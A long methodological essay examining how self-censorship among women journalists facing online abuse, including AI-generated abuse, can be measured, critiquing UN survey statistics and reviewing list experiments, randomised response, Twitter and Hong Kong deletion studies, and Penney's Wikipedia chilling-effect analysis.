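It's also not always clear who decided that a journalist should hold back. *The Chilling* reports that some employers told women to avoid "controversial" topics on social media as a precaution. A woman following her editor's orders isn't quite censoring herself, since the decision wasn't her own, but she might well report self-censorship in a survey. In the 2025 survey, 24 per cent of the women who had gone to the police said they came away feeling responsible for protecting themselves, for instance by leaving social media or not speaking publicly about contentious issues.

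The question covers only reactions to violence the respondent has experienced, so it misses journalists who censor themselves because of abuse aimed at others, such as the two younger colleagues of the invented reporter Dorota Wilk.

### Could the rise from 30 to 45 per cent be chance?

Posetti and colleagues checked the rise with a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two percentages with the size of gap that chance would usually produce. In 2020, 214 of 714 women said yes, and in 2025, 159 of 351. If the true rate had been the same in both years, the best estimate of it would come from putting the samples together, which gives 373 of 1,065, or 35 per cent. The standard error, meaning the typical size of a chance gap between samples this large, is then:

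√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/714 + 1/351)) = 0.031

The standard error of the gap is 3.1 percentage points. The gap is 15.3 points, or 4.9 standard errors, which matches the published result. Two random samples from an unchanged population would show a gap this large less than once in a million tries. If the samples had been random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise would run from about 9 to 22 points.

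But the samples were not random, and a z-test can't show whether a difference comes from a change in who answered. If somebody asked 714 people at a bus stop and 351 people in a hospital waiting room whether they felt ill, the z-score would be very large even if nobody's health had changed.

The recruitment also broke the test's assumptions in two ways, with opposite effects. Respondents who passed the link to colleagues probably passed it to people with similar experiences, so 351 answers contain less information than 351 independent ones. The gap would remain significant unless this reduced the effective sample sizes to about a sixth of the actual ones. Some women also answered both surveys, but the test treats the samples as separate. If those women tended to give the same answer twice, the overlap makes the published test slightly too cautious.

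A bigger problem is that the two percentages have different denominators. The 30 per cent is a share of all 714 women in the 2020 sample, including any who skipped the question, while the 45 per cent is a share of only those who answered. Skipping was common in 2020, when only 625 women answered the question about exposure and 596 the one about offline harm. *The Chilling* doesn't give the number who answered the self-censorship question that year, but 596 is a reasonable stand-in.

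Another fair comparison includes only women who had experienced abuse, since the others had no abuse to react to. There were 456 such women in 2020 and about 265 in 2025. The table is based on the assumption that every woman who reported self-censorship had experienced abuse.

| Share of women journalists who self-censor on social media | 2020 | 2025 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 30% (214 of 714) | 45% (159 of 351) | 15 |
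| Leaving out a likely number of skipped answers in 2020 | 36% (214 of 596) | 45% (159 of 351) | 9 |
| Only women who reported online violence | 47% (214 of 456) | 60% (159 of 265) | 13 |

Self-censorship rises in every row, but the size of the increase varies. UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*, the press release for the April report, describes a "50 per cent increase" in self-censorship. In the second row, the increase is about a quarter and the z-score falls to 2.9. That increase would no longer be statistically significant if the effective sample sizes were less than about half the actual ones, which is quite possible when colleagues recruit one another.

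The wording also changed. In 2020 the question was how the level of abuse affected respondents' work and contacts, and in 2025 it was how they had reacted. The 2025 wording is more direct and may have led more women to report self-censorship. Researchers could test this by giving each version to a random half of a new sample. Neither study reports a 2020 figure comparable to the 22 per cent who said they censored themselves at work, so these surveys can't show whether self-censorship in journalism itself has risen.

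### More harm, but not more exposure

Two other results from the same surveys help to interpret the rise. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence in the course of their work was 73 per cent in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who had experienced offline abuse, harassment or attacks that they connected with online violence rose from 20 per cent (119 of 596) to 42 per cent (about 147 of 353). The offline category covers anything from verbal harassment to stalking and physical assault.

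The rise in offline harm is more than seven standard errors, and the counting problem doesn't explain it, because both percentages leave out women who skipped the question. The 2025 form added a "prefer not to say" option, which 6.5 per cent of respondents chose. Excluding them would raise the 2025 figure to about 44 per cent, so the new option makes the rise look slightly smaller than it was.

The answers cover a whole career, though. The 2025 statement began "I have experienced", with no time limit, and Posetti and colleagues report that the question was the same in 2020. A woman attacked in 2017 would say yes in both surveys. If 5 per cent of the women who had not yet suffered offline harm suffered it each year, the share harmed in a fixed group would rise from 20 to 38 per cent in five years, with no change in the yearly risk. Since the organisers invited people from 2020 back, some of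 the doubling may have happened this way. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same process should have pushed exposure up as well.

So the same share of women reported abuse, but many more of those who did reported serious consequences. One explanation is that the abuse itself got worse. Another is that the 2025 survey attracted, or kept to the end, women who had suffered more. Other answers don't settle it. The share who had gone to the police doubled from 11 to 22 per cent, and the share who had taken legal action rose from 8 to 14. Both explanations predict this. (The 2020 percentages here again use all 714 women, so these rises are somewhat too large.)

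The 42 per cent figure has also been misdescribed when repeated. *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists*, an October 2026 podcast page from Columbia Journalism Review, reported that the figure had doubled since 2020 but did not mention how the researchers had found their respondents. Its introduction describes both surveys as covering human rights defenders, activists and journalists, but the 2020 survey was of journalists, and the 42 per cent is the 2025 figure for journalists alone.

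### The people who gave up

In 2025, 1,588 people began the survey and 874 (55 per cent) answered all the key questions. The results exclude the other 714, who may differ from those who finished. A calculation can show how much any difference could affect the results.

Posetti and colleagues don't give a completion rate for women journalists. If it was also 55 per cent, about 638 women started the survey, and 287 of them didn't answer the self-censorship question, which 351 did. The share of all 638 who censored themselves on social media would then be between 25 per cent (159 women), if none of the 287 did, and 70 per cent (446 women), if all of them did.

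These are worst-case bounds. They are 45 points apart because 45% of people dropped out, and a sample ten times larger with the same dropout rate would not narrow the gap. Any figure between them is consistent with the published data.

Both extremes are very unlikely. If the women who gave up were half as likely to censor themselves as those who finished, the rate would be 35 per cent, and if they were one and a half times as likely, it would be 55 per cent. The higher rate is plausible because a long questionnaire about threats and sexual harassment is hard to get through for somebody who has recently experienced them. The lower one is plausible because somebody who has had only a few rude replies may stop when many of the questions don't apply to her.

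The 2020 survey may have had the same problem. The validity check removed a quarter of the 1,210 responses, and some of those may have been unfinished questionnaires from real journalists. If all of them were, and women were as likely to drop out as men, the worst-case range for 2020 is 22 to 48 per cent. That overlaps with the 2025 range, so the worst-case bounds can't show that self-censorship rose.

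If the 2020 rate was 30 per cent, it could have stayed there in 2025 only if about 11 per cent of the women who dropped out were censoring themselves, a quarter of the rate among those who finished. That is hard to believe. If the right figure for 2020 is 36 per cent, about 24 per cent of the drop-outs would be enough, which is roughly half the finishers' rate and more plausible. A real rise among the women these networks reach is still more likely, but it could be much smaller than 15 points.

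Posetti and colleagues could reduce this uncertainty with data they already have. Many of the 714 people who gave up must have answered some questions first. If the question about exposure came early, the researchers could compare the answers of those who later quit with those of people who finished. Similar answers would make a large bias less likely. If they can match responses across the two surveys, they could also look separately at the women who answered both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 women answered both, and that 20 of them began to censor themselves between the surveys while six stopped doing so. That would be better evidence of a rise than a comparison of two different groups, because neither the networks nor the drop-outs could have caused the change.

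### Surveys of other journalists

Neither UN survey can give a rate for journalists in general. The 2025 sample included 210 men, but the two published reports analyse only the women's answers. The men's answers would be useful, even from a purposive sample. If men had also become much more likely to say they censored themselves, an explanation based only on misogynistic abuse would look incomplete.

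The European Federation of Journalists, whose member unions represent both men and women, surveyed 23 union representatives rather than journalists themselves. *Ending the Silence on Online Harassment of Journalists* (Vialle, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of them, about 13 people, had seen members withdraw from social media because of harassment, and 69 per cent mentioned members' fear for their own safety or that of people close to them. Reports from 13 unions are good evidence that withdrawal is widespread in Europe, but they don't show what share of the federation's 296,000 journalists have withdrawn. Vialle calls self-censorship a frequent consequence of harassment but gives no percentage, and recommends that unions start collecting data on it.

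The earlier surveys listed in *The Chilling* mostly measure exposure to abuse, and their results vary widely with the question asked. In 2014, 23 per cent of 921 women journalists told the International Women's Media Foundation and a partner organisation that they had experienced online "intimidation, threats or abuse" in relation to their work. In the foundation's 2018 survey, 63 per cent of 597 women said somebody had harassed or abused them online at least once. A Council of Europe survey of 940 journalists in 2017 found that 53 per cent had faced some form of cyber harassment, a term that included smear campaigns. In Canada, 69 per cent of women in an industry-wide survey in late 2021 reported online threats or harassment within the past year.

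*The Chilling* warns that these surveys can't be compared directly, but still takes them together as a sign that abuse has become much worse over the decade. The numbers are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The Canadian survey covered one year and the UNESCO survey a whole career, but their results are only four points apart. If answers about abuse depend this much on wording and sampling, answers about self-censorship probably depend on them even more, because people usually agree that a death threat is abuse but may disagree about whether leaving out a name is self-censorship.

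National surveys of the profession choose respondents in a better way. *The Chilling* reports that Sweden's journalists' union surveyed its own members in 2016, for example, so it had a known list of people to contact. For Britain, the Reuters Institute's *UK journalists in the 2020s* (2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,130 journalists, conducted between September and November 2023. It was part of the Worlds of Journalism Study, which covers journalists in many countries. The sample includes men as well as women and was not recruited through organisations concerned with online violence, so journalists who had never been abused had as much reason to reply as anyone else.

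The British researchers added two questions on safety because, according to the Reuters Institute, they wanted to know how hostility affects journalists' well-being and the news they produce. One was how often respondents had experienced each of a list of actions "in the last five years". Answers about a fixed period can go down as well as up when researchers repeat the survey. They would also show whether abuse had become more frequent even if the share of journalists experiencing it had stayed the same, which is one possible explanation for the UN results. But the answers measure exposure to abuse, so they don't show how many journalists censored themselves.

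Two questions added to such a survey would give a usable figure. The first could ask, "In the past 12 months, have you dropped or softened a story, or avoided a subject, because you feared abuse?" The second would ask the same about posts on social media. Everyone would answer, including journalists who had never been targeted, so the results would cover bystanders like Wilk's younger colleagues. Those who said yes could then report how many stories were involved and whether AI-made abuse was part of what they feared.

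With 1,130 respondents, a result of 22 per cent would have a margin of error of about two and a half points. Even a representative sample can miss journalists who are too frightened or too busy to reply. But it would cover a whole profession in one country, and researchers could repeat the survey there every few years with the same wording.

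## How can self-censorship be measured without asking directly?

A direct question works only if journalists know that they have censored themselves and are willing to admit it. Researchers can instead ask in a way that hides each person's answer, even from the researcher, or look at what journalists did. Hiding answers requires much larger samples than most surveys of journalists have. Records of behaviour come mostly from social media, where a journalist's silence harms the public least.

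### Why a direct answer can be wrong

Suppose a researcher asks a reporter whether she has dropped a story out of fear. She has, but she may say no. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only if the respondent has somebody in mind, thinks this person could find out the answer, thinks this person prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. The reporter meets all four conditions if she suspects that her editor will see the form, knows that he is proud of a paper that doesn't back down, and fears losing her job if she says yes. If she believed a promise of anonymity, a direct question might work well.

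A reporter who thinks of herself as brave may not want to admit, even to herself, that she gave in, or she may have forgotten that she made a decision. Anonymity doesn't help in either case. Interviews may do better, because an interviewer can go back over particular stories. *These Topics Are Off-Limits*, a study of Lithuanian journalism, defines self-censorship as the point at which something is publishable in principle but the expected harm from publishing it has become "too high". The study used 15 long interviews from 2025 and 2026, 13 with journalists and two with newsroom leaders, to examine how journalists rationalise such moments. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate how common self-censorship is.

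Direct questions can also produce estimates that are too high, for instance when the survey is openly about abuse. In *Study Title-Based Framing Effects on Reports of Sexual Violence Factors*, Anderson and colleagues (2021) offered American college students four studies with identical questions and different titles. Among those who chose "Questionnaires about Sexual Assault", 33.9 per cent reported experiences that count as rape, against 21.1 per cent of those who chose "Questionnaires about Health". The 782 students chose which study to take, so Anderson and colleagues can't tell whether the title attracted more victims or changed how people answered.

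An earlier experiment changed a survey's sponsor but kept the questions the same. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, women reported more sexual harassment when the survey came from a feminist group and was presented as being about harassment than when it came from a "Work Environment Institute" and was presented as being about the atmosphere at work. In *What is Sexual Harassment?* (2007), Galesic and Tourangeau suggest three reasons. Respondents try to be helpful, they use the sponsor as a clue to what a vague question means, and they remember relevant incidents more easily. If they remember more, the higher figure would be more accurate. A survey presented as being about violence against women journalists could therefore exaggerate self-censorship, or it could help women remember stories they had dropped.

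Researchers could separate these effects by recruiting journalists for a study of "working conditions" and then showing a random half of them a questionnaire headed "online violence". Everyone would have agreed to take part under the same title, so any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the heading.

People also overstate opinions that are easy to voice. Asia Research News' *International Journal of Public Opinion Research* (2026) summarises two online experiments by University of Osaka researchers. When asked directly, 45.1 per cent of respondents agreed that the mass media are harmful to society. The list experiment, an indirect method, gave an estimate of 29.7 per cent.

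### The list experiment

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the list experiment in a 1984 dissertation, and researchers first used it to study drug use. It lets people report something without saying so. A version for journalists could start with four harmless statements about the past 12 months:

- I worked on a public holiday.
- I interviewed somebody by video call.
- I won a journalism prize.
- I reported from another country.

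The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group reads four statements and reports only how many are true, not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "I dropped or softened a story because I feared abuse". If someone in the second group answers "three", nobody can tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

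Suppose the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3. Because chance decided who went into which group, the second group would also have averaged about 1.9 on the harmless statements alone. The extra 0.4 must come from the fifth statement. Each person for whom it is true adds one to the total, so about 40 people in every 100 must have counted it:

share who censored themselves = 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, or 40 per cent

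This works only if the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four, and if they report the count honestly. Journalists for whom all five statements are true may say "four", because answering "five" would reveal that they had dropped a story. Researchers reduce this problem by including one statement that is true of nearly everyone and one that is true of hardly anyone. They also look for statements that are rarely true of the same person.

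The price of this privacy is precision. Take the 351 women journalists who answered the UN Women question on self-censorship, and suppose the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically lie about one away from the average. Splitting the sample gives groups of 175 and 176, and the standard error of the difference is:

√(1/175 + 1/176) = 0.107

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of 21 percentage points, so the 40 per cent could be anything from 19 to 61 per cent. A direct question to the same number of people would have a margin of about five points, if the sample were random.

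List experiments are less precise than direct questions, partly because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement. The variation in answers to the harmless statements, which helps conceal each person's answer, also adds noise to the estimate. Blair and colleagues calculated that a list experiment with typical lists would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Most countries may not have 28,000 journalists willing to answer a survey.

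Direct questions give more precise estimates than list experiments but can be biased, so the choice between them depends on how much people misreport. Blair and colleagues found that, with a sample of 1,000, a list experiment gets closer to the truth on average only if the direct answer is off by more than 5.5 points. The threshold falls to four points for a sample of 2,000, and the same formula gives about nine points for 351 people, the size of UN Women's survey. Comparing the two methods across 264 list experiments, they found that the error in direct answers is usually less than ten points. Respondents underreported vote buying by about eight points and overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14. So in a survey the size of UN Women's, a list experiment would improve on a direct question only if journalists hide their self-censorship about as much as people hide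 selling their votes, or more.

Comparing groups is harder still. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it exceeded 20 percentage points. It could not show whether women who suspected AI was used in their abuse censored themselves more than other targets did, unless the difference was very large.

Two changes to the design help. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, and the sensitive statement is in the first list for half the respondents and in the second for the other half. This halves the variance and would cut the margin of error from 21 points to about 15. Another design asks the direct question first and gives the list only to people who say no. If 22 per cent admit to self-censorship and the list gives an estimate of 10 per cent among the rest, the total is about 30 per cent. But this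 design assumes that nobody falsely says yes, so the total would still include any exaggeration caused by framing the survey around abuse.

### What list experiments have found

Political scientists have already used list experiments to study self-censorship in China. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, estimated that support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people answered directly than when they answered through a list. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. These figures don't carry over to newsrooms, because they measure whether people hide opinions from a survey researcher, and a journalist could be open with a researcher but still leave a minister's name out of an article. They do show that a list can bring out answers people are afraid to give directly.

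No one seems to have published a list experiment on journalists who censor themselves because of abuse. Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017 and found 487, but only vote buying, voter turnout, prejudice and support for authoritarian regimes had enough studies to analyse separately.

One of the vote-buying studies is still a useful parallel. After Kenya's 2007 election, a survey of 1,927 people asked, both directly and with lists, whether a politician had given them money and whether the money had decided their vote. The two methods gave similar results for receiving money, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for being influenced by it. Respondents were apparently willing to report receiving money but reluctant to admit that it had influenced them. If journalists are similar, direct questions will measure their exposure to abuse better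 than their self-censorship.

### Dice and invented scenarios

Randomised response, which dates from 1965, hides the answer with a chance device instead of a list. Each journalist rolls a die in private. On a one she must answer "yes", on a six she must answer "no", and on anything else she answers truthfully. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about her. But the researcher knows that a sixth of all respondents had to say yes and that two-thirds answered the question, so:

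share who say yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

If 43.3 per cent say yes, the estimated true share is 40 per cent. With 351 people, the margin of error is about eight points, compared with 21 for the list experiment.

The method depends on people following the rules. A reporter who has never dropped a story may refuse to say that she has because of a die roll. If half of those who roll a one say "no" instead of the required "yes", the estimate falls from 40 per cent to 28. Journalists may be especially likely to break the rules because their work teaches them to distrust official assurances.

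In a scenario experiment, participants don't have to admit to censoring themselves. The researcher describes an invented situation and changes one detail at random. For example, every participant might read that a reporter has invoices showing that a city overpaid a politician's relative. In one version she has received some insulting emails, and in the other somebody has circulated a fake nude of her and published her address. The researcher then asks whether the participant would publish in her place. Suppose 70 per cent say yes to the first version and 55 per cent to the second. With 351 participants, the margin of error on that 15-point difference is about ten points. The difference is an effect of the abuse, not of the kind of reporter who attracts abuse, because chance decided who read which version. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide from a network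 of governance researchers, gives random assignment as the reason to run experiments inside surveys.

Responses to scenarios show only what journalists say they would do, and they may overstate their courage when the threat is hypothetical. Asking what "most of your colleagues" would do may produce a more honest answer, because a journalist can describe fear without admitting that she feels it, though she may be wrong about her colleagues. Scenarios are best for comparing kinds of abuse, such as the same threat with and without a deepfake. They are poor evidence of how many stories journalists drop.

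### Pauses on Twitter

Researchers can look for self-censorship in records of behaviour, which don't depend on what anyone admits. Yian Wang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois used such records in *The Chilling*, a 2025 study with the same title as UNESCO's report, to examine whether journalists take longer to post again after a thread full of attacks.

The data came from 13 women journalists who posted on Twitter in English between 2018 and 2022. Five were from China, three from India, two from the UK, and one each from the US, Pakistan and Lebanon. News reports had named them as targets of abuse, and each had at least 11,000 followers. Their tweets and the replies they received totaled about 3.1 million.

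The researchers sorted replies by whether they came from attackers, supporters or bystanders. Attackers wrote toxic replies, including personal attacks on the journalist, while supporters agreed with her without being toxic. Everyone else was a bystander, including people who insulted each other. Two annotators labelled about 5,000 replies per journalist by hand. They agreed on only 70 per cent of an initial batch, and settled their disagreements by discussion before dividing up the remaining work. The researchers then trained a model on these labels, using each reply's content and its place in the conversation. The model correctly classified 82 per cent of the labelled replies kept out of training, and the researchers used it to label the replies that the annotators had not.

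One study compared the share of replies to each post that came from attackers with how long the journalist waited before posting again. The median wait was 46.2 hours after threads with no attackers and 46.0 hours after threads in which attackers wrote less than a fifth of the replies. It was about 23.5 hours longer after threads in which attackers wrote more than 80 per cent. According to the statistical test, the odds of a difference this large arising by chance were about one in 20 million.

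The caption of the paper's box plot, which shows the spread of waiting times, describes longer gaps after the most hostile threads, but the main text describes the same plot as showing a "slightly shorter" gap. The medians and the rest of the paper support "longer", so "slightly shorter" is probably a mistake, but readers can't check without the data.

The odds of one in 20 million are also misleading, because the test treats thousands of gaps as independent when they come from 13 people. Differences between those people could produce the whole result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one journalist posts every 24 hours and attackers dominate 20 of her 1,000 threads. Another posts every 72 hours and attackers dominate 60 of her 300. Neither changes her pace, but their combined average wait is 60 hours after the hostile threads and 33 after the others, which looks like a chilling effect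 of more than a day. The researchers also plotted each journalist separately. Most seemed to slow down when attackers wrote over half the replies, while some appeared unaffected. That makes an illusory effect less likely, but the researchers gave no figures for individual journalists.

It's also unclear how much abuse the hostile threads contained, because the categories depend on the attackers' share of replies, not their number. A post with a single reply, from an attacker, counts as highly toxic, while a post with 1,000 replies, including 300 attacks, falls between the categories and drops out of the comparison. Attackers wrote only 12.6 per cent of replies overall, so many of the threads they dominated may have been very short. The model's mistakes matter most in short threads, where one wrong label can move a thread from one extreme to the other.

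The researchers also did not control for the news cycle. If Wilk posts a long investigation on a Friday afternoon, receives a wave of abuse and then takes the weekend off, the long gap that follows is not caused by fear. The researchers mention political events, editorial schedules and personal habits as other possible causes. Comparing each journalist's gaps only with her own gaps after posts on similar subjects and on the same day of the week would control for some of these causes.

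The choice of journalists could also hide an effect. The researchers selected women who were active on Twitter during the period, so they probably left out any reporter who closed her account in 2019 because of abuse. A study of pauses among women who stayed will miss these departures, which are a stronger reaction than a pause.

The 23.5-hour figure covers abuse in general and dates from before image generators and chatbots were widely available. It is unknown whether pauses are longer now, and Twitter has changed so much since then that the figure is a poor guide.

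### Deleted posts in Hong Kong

Self-censorship is easier to measure around a sudden event with a known date. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, which made vaguely defined "secessionist" and "seditious" speech a crime. Wang and Mayer took tweets that had been archived as people posted them in 2019, before the law, and later checked which were still online. They identified Hong Kong users by the location in their profiles, and ran the same check on users in three other cities and on a random sample of users who listed any location.

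| Share that had disappeared or gone private (per cent) | Hong Kong | Taipei | New York | Tokyo | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts locked | 8.9 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Accounts deleted | 14.9 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 2019 tweets deleted from accounts still public | 34.1 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 15.0 |

Hong Kong users had deleted 34.1 per cent of their 2019 tweets, 2.3 times the 15 per cent deleted by the random sample. (The paper's text gives "247%" more likely, but the correct figure, based on its own table, is 127 per cent.) The claim that Hong Kong users were over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts is true only of locking them, since they deleted accounts at almost the same rate as everyone else. Wang and Mayer conclude that people stayed on Twitter but hid what they had posted.

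The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Hong Kong's deletion rate is about six points higher, instead of 19, when compared with New York or Tokyo, and no different when compared with Taipei. Wang and Mayer point out that the law applies to speech anywhere in the world, so Taiwanese people who travel to China had reason to delete tweets too. That is plausible, and it would make Taipei a bad control group. But people in Hong Kong and Taipei may share habits unrelated to the law, which would also fit the table.

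The archives and the later check also do not show when a user deleted a tweet, only that it existed in 2019 and was gone by the time of the check. Some tweets may have disappeared during the 2019 protests, before anybody had proposed the law. Wang and Mayer, however, cite a news report that users of a popular Hong Kong forum were urging each other to delete old posts as the law approached.

In Wang and Mayer's tables, 36 per cent of the Hong Kong tweets that contained politically sensitive words had become inaccessible, through deletion or because the account had closed or gone private, compared with 56 per cent of all Hong Kong tweets. If the two tables count the same thing, sensitive tweets were less likely to disappear than others, the opposite of what fear of the law should produce. Wang and Mayer don't discuss this, and compare Hong Kong's sensitive tweets only with sensitive tweets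 from other cities, where the rates were a little lower.

Their second analysis is stronger because it follows the same people through time. They collected about seven million tweets that 1,500 Hong Kong users posted from January 2019 to the middle of 2022, and eight million from 1,500 users elsewhere. For each week, they calculated the share of tweets containing words that Chinese chat apps censor for political reasons, or related terms. They also tracked words nobody would need to avoid, about topics like games, pop music, food and travel. Reviewers checked the word lists by reading 100 tweets from each set. Seven of the sensitive tweets were not about Hong Kong politics, and two of the harmless ones were.

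In Hong Kong, the share of sensitive tweets peaked in August 2019 at the height of the protests, fell as they subsided, and rose again in the summer of 2020. It dropped quickly after July 2020 and never recovered. The share of tweets about harmless subjects stayed fairly steady, so users weren't simply losing interest in Twitter. Penney's theory predicts this kind of conformity, in which people keep posting but about other things, and a count of posts would miss it.

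The end of the protests could explain part of the decline, because people talk less about demonstrations when there are none. Wang and Mayer acknowledge that they did not separate the law's effect from other causes. They also found that Hong Kong users tweeted less and less about Covid-19, even during the city's worst wave in March 2022. It isn't clear whether users had become cautious about this subject too or tweeted less for some other reason, such as moving their conversations to other platforms.

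Wang and Mayer leave open whether journalists react differently from other users. Their method would suit journalists well, because many post under their own names and attacks on them can often be dated. A researcher could save the public posts of several hundred consenting journalists every week and record who deletes which posts in the days after an attack. Weekly copies would solve the timing problem, but the researchers would then hold posts that frightened people wanted to get rid of, and would need to protect those copies.

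### Does posting less mean publishing less?

A journalist who pauses for 23.5 hours on Twitter may only be busy writing. Tracking pauses can also miss self-censorship, because Wilk might drop the invoices and still post as usual about football and the weather.

In the UN Women survey, more than half of the women journalists who held back on social media did not report holding back at work. Posting less is therefore a poor measure of lost reporting, although it may still matter for freelancers who find work and sources online, and for readers who get their news from journalists' posts.

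A change in the subjects journalists post about could still be useful as an early warning, if researchers first checked it against published work. They would need posts and articles by the same journalists from before and after an attack, sorted by subject as Wang and Mayer sorted tweets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 attacked journalists stop posting about the subject that provoked the attack, and that 30 of those 40 also stop writing articles about it, compared with six of the other 60. A change in subject on social media would then be a good sign of a change in the newspaper, and much quicker to detect. If instead 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 stopped writing articles about it, the rate would be 30 per cent in both groups, and the posts would not show what coverage the public had lost.

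## How can the effect of AI be separated from other causes?

The total effect of abuse can be very different from the effect of AI, because some of the abuse would have happened anyway. Suppose that in an imaginary country without AI, attackers target 100 reporters and 20 of them drop a story. With AI tools, the attackers target the same 100, using AI against 60 of them, and also use AI against 50 reporters whom nobody would have bothered to attack by hand. If 20 per cent of reporters drop a story after an ordinary attack and 30 per cent after an attack with AI, then 8 of the 40 reporters attacked without AI and 33 of the 110 attacked with it drop one. That is 41 more dropped stories than there would be with no abuse, and 21 more than there would be without AI. Of those 21, six are dropped because AI made the attacks on the 60 more frightening, and 15 because the attacks on the 50 would not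 otherwise have happened.

A researcher who compared reporters attacked with and without AI would find the ten-point gap, multiply it by 110 and attribute only 11 stories to AI. This misses the other ten because it ignores AI's effect on the number of attacks. Researchers can find those only by comparing periods or places with and without the tools.

### Rival explanations

Between the UN surveys of 2020 and 2025, the share of women journalists who said they censored themselves on social media rose from 30 to 45 per cent. AI tools spread in those years, but so did other pressures that could silence journalists. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so comparing 2020 with 2025 can't separate the effects of changes at the platform from those of generative AI. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his 2025 book, Penney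 writes that X now amplifies harassment and abuse. He also blames threats of prosecution by the US government. Posetti, who led the UN surveys, places the abuse in a wider political context, saying in a Columbia Journalism Review podcast that "there's a global rollback of women's rights happening before our eyes."

Lawsuits are another possible cause. *Studying Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation*, an early US research note on suits that punish people for speaking up, says that courts assume these suits have a chilling effect. That assumption is reasonable, since even a hopeless suit forces the defendant to hire a lawyer. Job insecurity could have the same effect without any threat, because a freelancer with fewer commissions has more reason to avoid subjects that make editors nervous.

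Some people censor themselves on social media for reasons unrelated to abuse. Penney cites a survey of over 2,200 American social media users, conducted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a consulting firm had harvested Facebook data. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent said they censored themselves because of privacy concerns. UN Women asked only about reactions to online violence, but a woman with several reasons for posting less may not be able to say which one mattered.

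Controlling for offline attacks, which women journalists reported twice as often in 2025 as in 2020, needs more care because AI-enabled abuse can lead to them. If a fake nude leads a stranger to follow a reporter home, and she then stops posting, the stalking is part of the fake's effect. Comparing only women who have had the same offline experiences would remove some of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

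The survey figures limit how much of the rise in self-censorship AI can explain. At the 2020 rate, about 105 of the 351 women who answered in 2025 would have said they censored themselves on social media, but 159 did. Only about 61 women said AI had played a part in their abuse, and at the old rate 18 of those would have censored themselves anyway. Even if AI caused all the other 43 to censor themselves, it would account for only about four-fifths of the 54 extra women. If the 2020 rate was really 36 per cent, as the skipped answers suggest, AI could explain the whole rise, but only if it caused nearly every target who would otherwise not have censored herself to do so. This calculation leaves out women who didn't recognise AI-made abuse and women frightened by abuse aimed at others.

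### Why AI might matter in its own right

Posetti and colleagues argue that generative AI has made it "much easier and cheaper" to produce abuse, and that the results are more believable. The first claim is convincing for images, because a nudify app replaces skills that most abusers never had. It is weaker for impersonation, which was already easy. Penney describes how someone impersonated the novelist Stephanie Feldman without AI, using only a photo and a Twitter login to portray her as a supporter of "white genocide". She received daily threats for months, censored her writing and withdrew from the internet.

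The Grok surge of January 2026 showed how many images one tool can produce in days, but nobody has counted the journalists depicted in them. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, which suggests that AI tools did not bring abuse to many new targets. The surveys counted women, not messages, so the amount of abuse per target could still have grown.

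The best evidence that realism matters is a handful of cases such as the manipulated video of Dinko Gruhonjić, which established Serbian media shared. A crude photomontage would not have fooled them. Realism probably matters more for invented quotes than for fake nudes, because a fake can humiliate someone without being believable.

The case that AI has a separate effect is strongest for sexual content, because anyone with a public photograph can now be a target. Most of the people depicted are women. However, only about 16 women journalists in the UN Women survey reported deepfakes or manipulated images, so even a severe effect on each of them would hardly change the overall figure.

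Posetti and colleagues conclude there is "strong evidence" that AI already plays a significant role in online violence. This conclusion is about how often attackers use AI, not whether AI-assisted abuse silences more women than other abuse.

### Before and after: the Wikipedia study

When researchers have only one set of figures over time and no comparison group, they can use an interrupted time series. They fit a line to the months before an event, extend it past the event, and treat the gap between that line and the actual figures as the effect. This is better than comparing averages before and after, because that comparison would count a decline already under way as an effect.

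In 2016 Penney used this method to look for a chilling effect among Wikipedia readers after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney took 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. Their answers averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which Penney considers noteworthy, although it is below the midpoint.

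Average monthly views fell by 19 per cent after June 2013, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney then fitted this model:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013 + error

*a* is the starting level and *b* is the monthly growth before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so *c* measures the jump or drop in views that month, and *d* measures any change in monthly growth. Penney estimated a sudden drop of 995,085 views, more than 30 per cent of the May total, and no significant change in monthly growth.

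In these results, whether the effect looked temporary or lasting depended on one of the 48 articles, the page on Hamas. War in Gaza had pushed views of that page to 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Without that page, views dropped suddenly by 693,617, or just under 25 per cent, and the trend went from a gain of 41,421 views a month before the drop to a loss of 26,092 a month after it.

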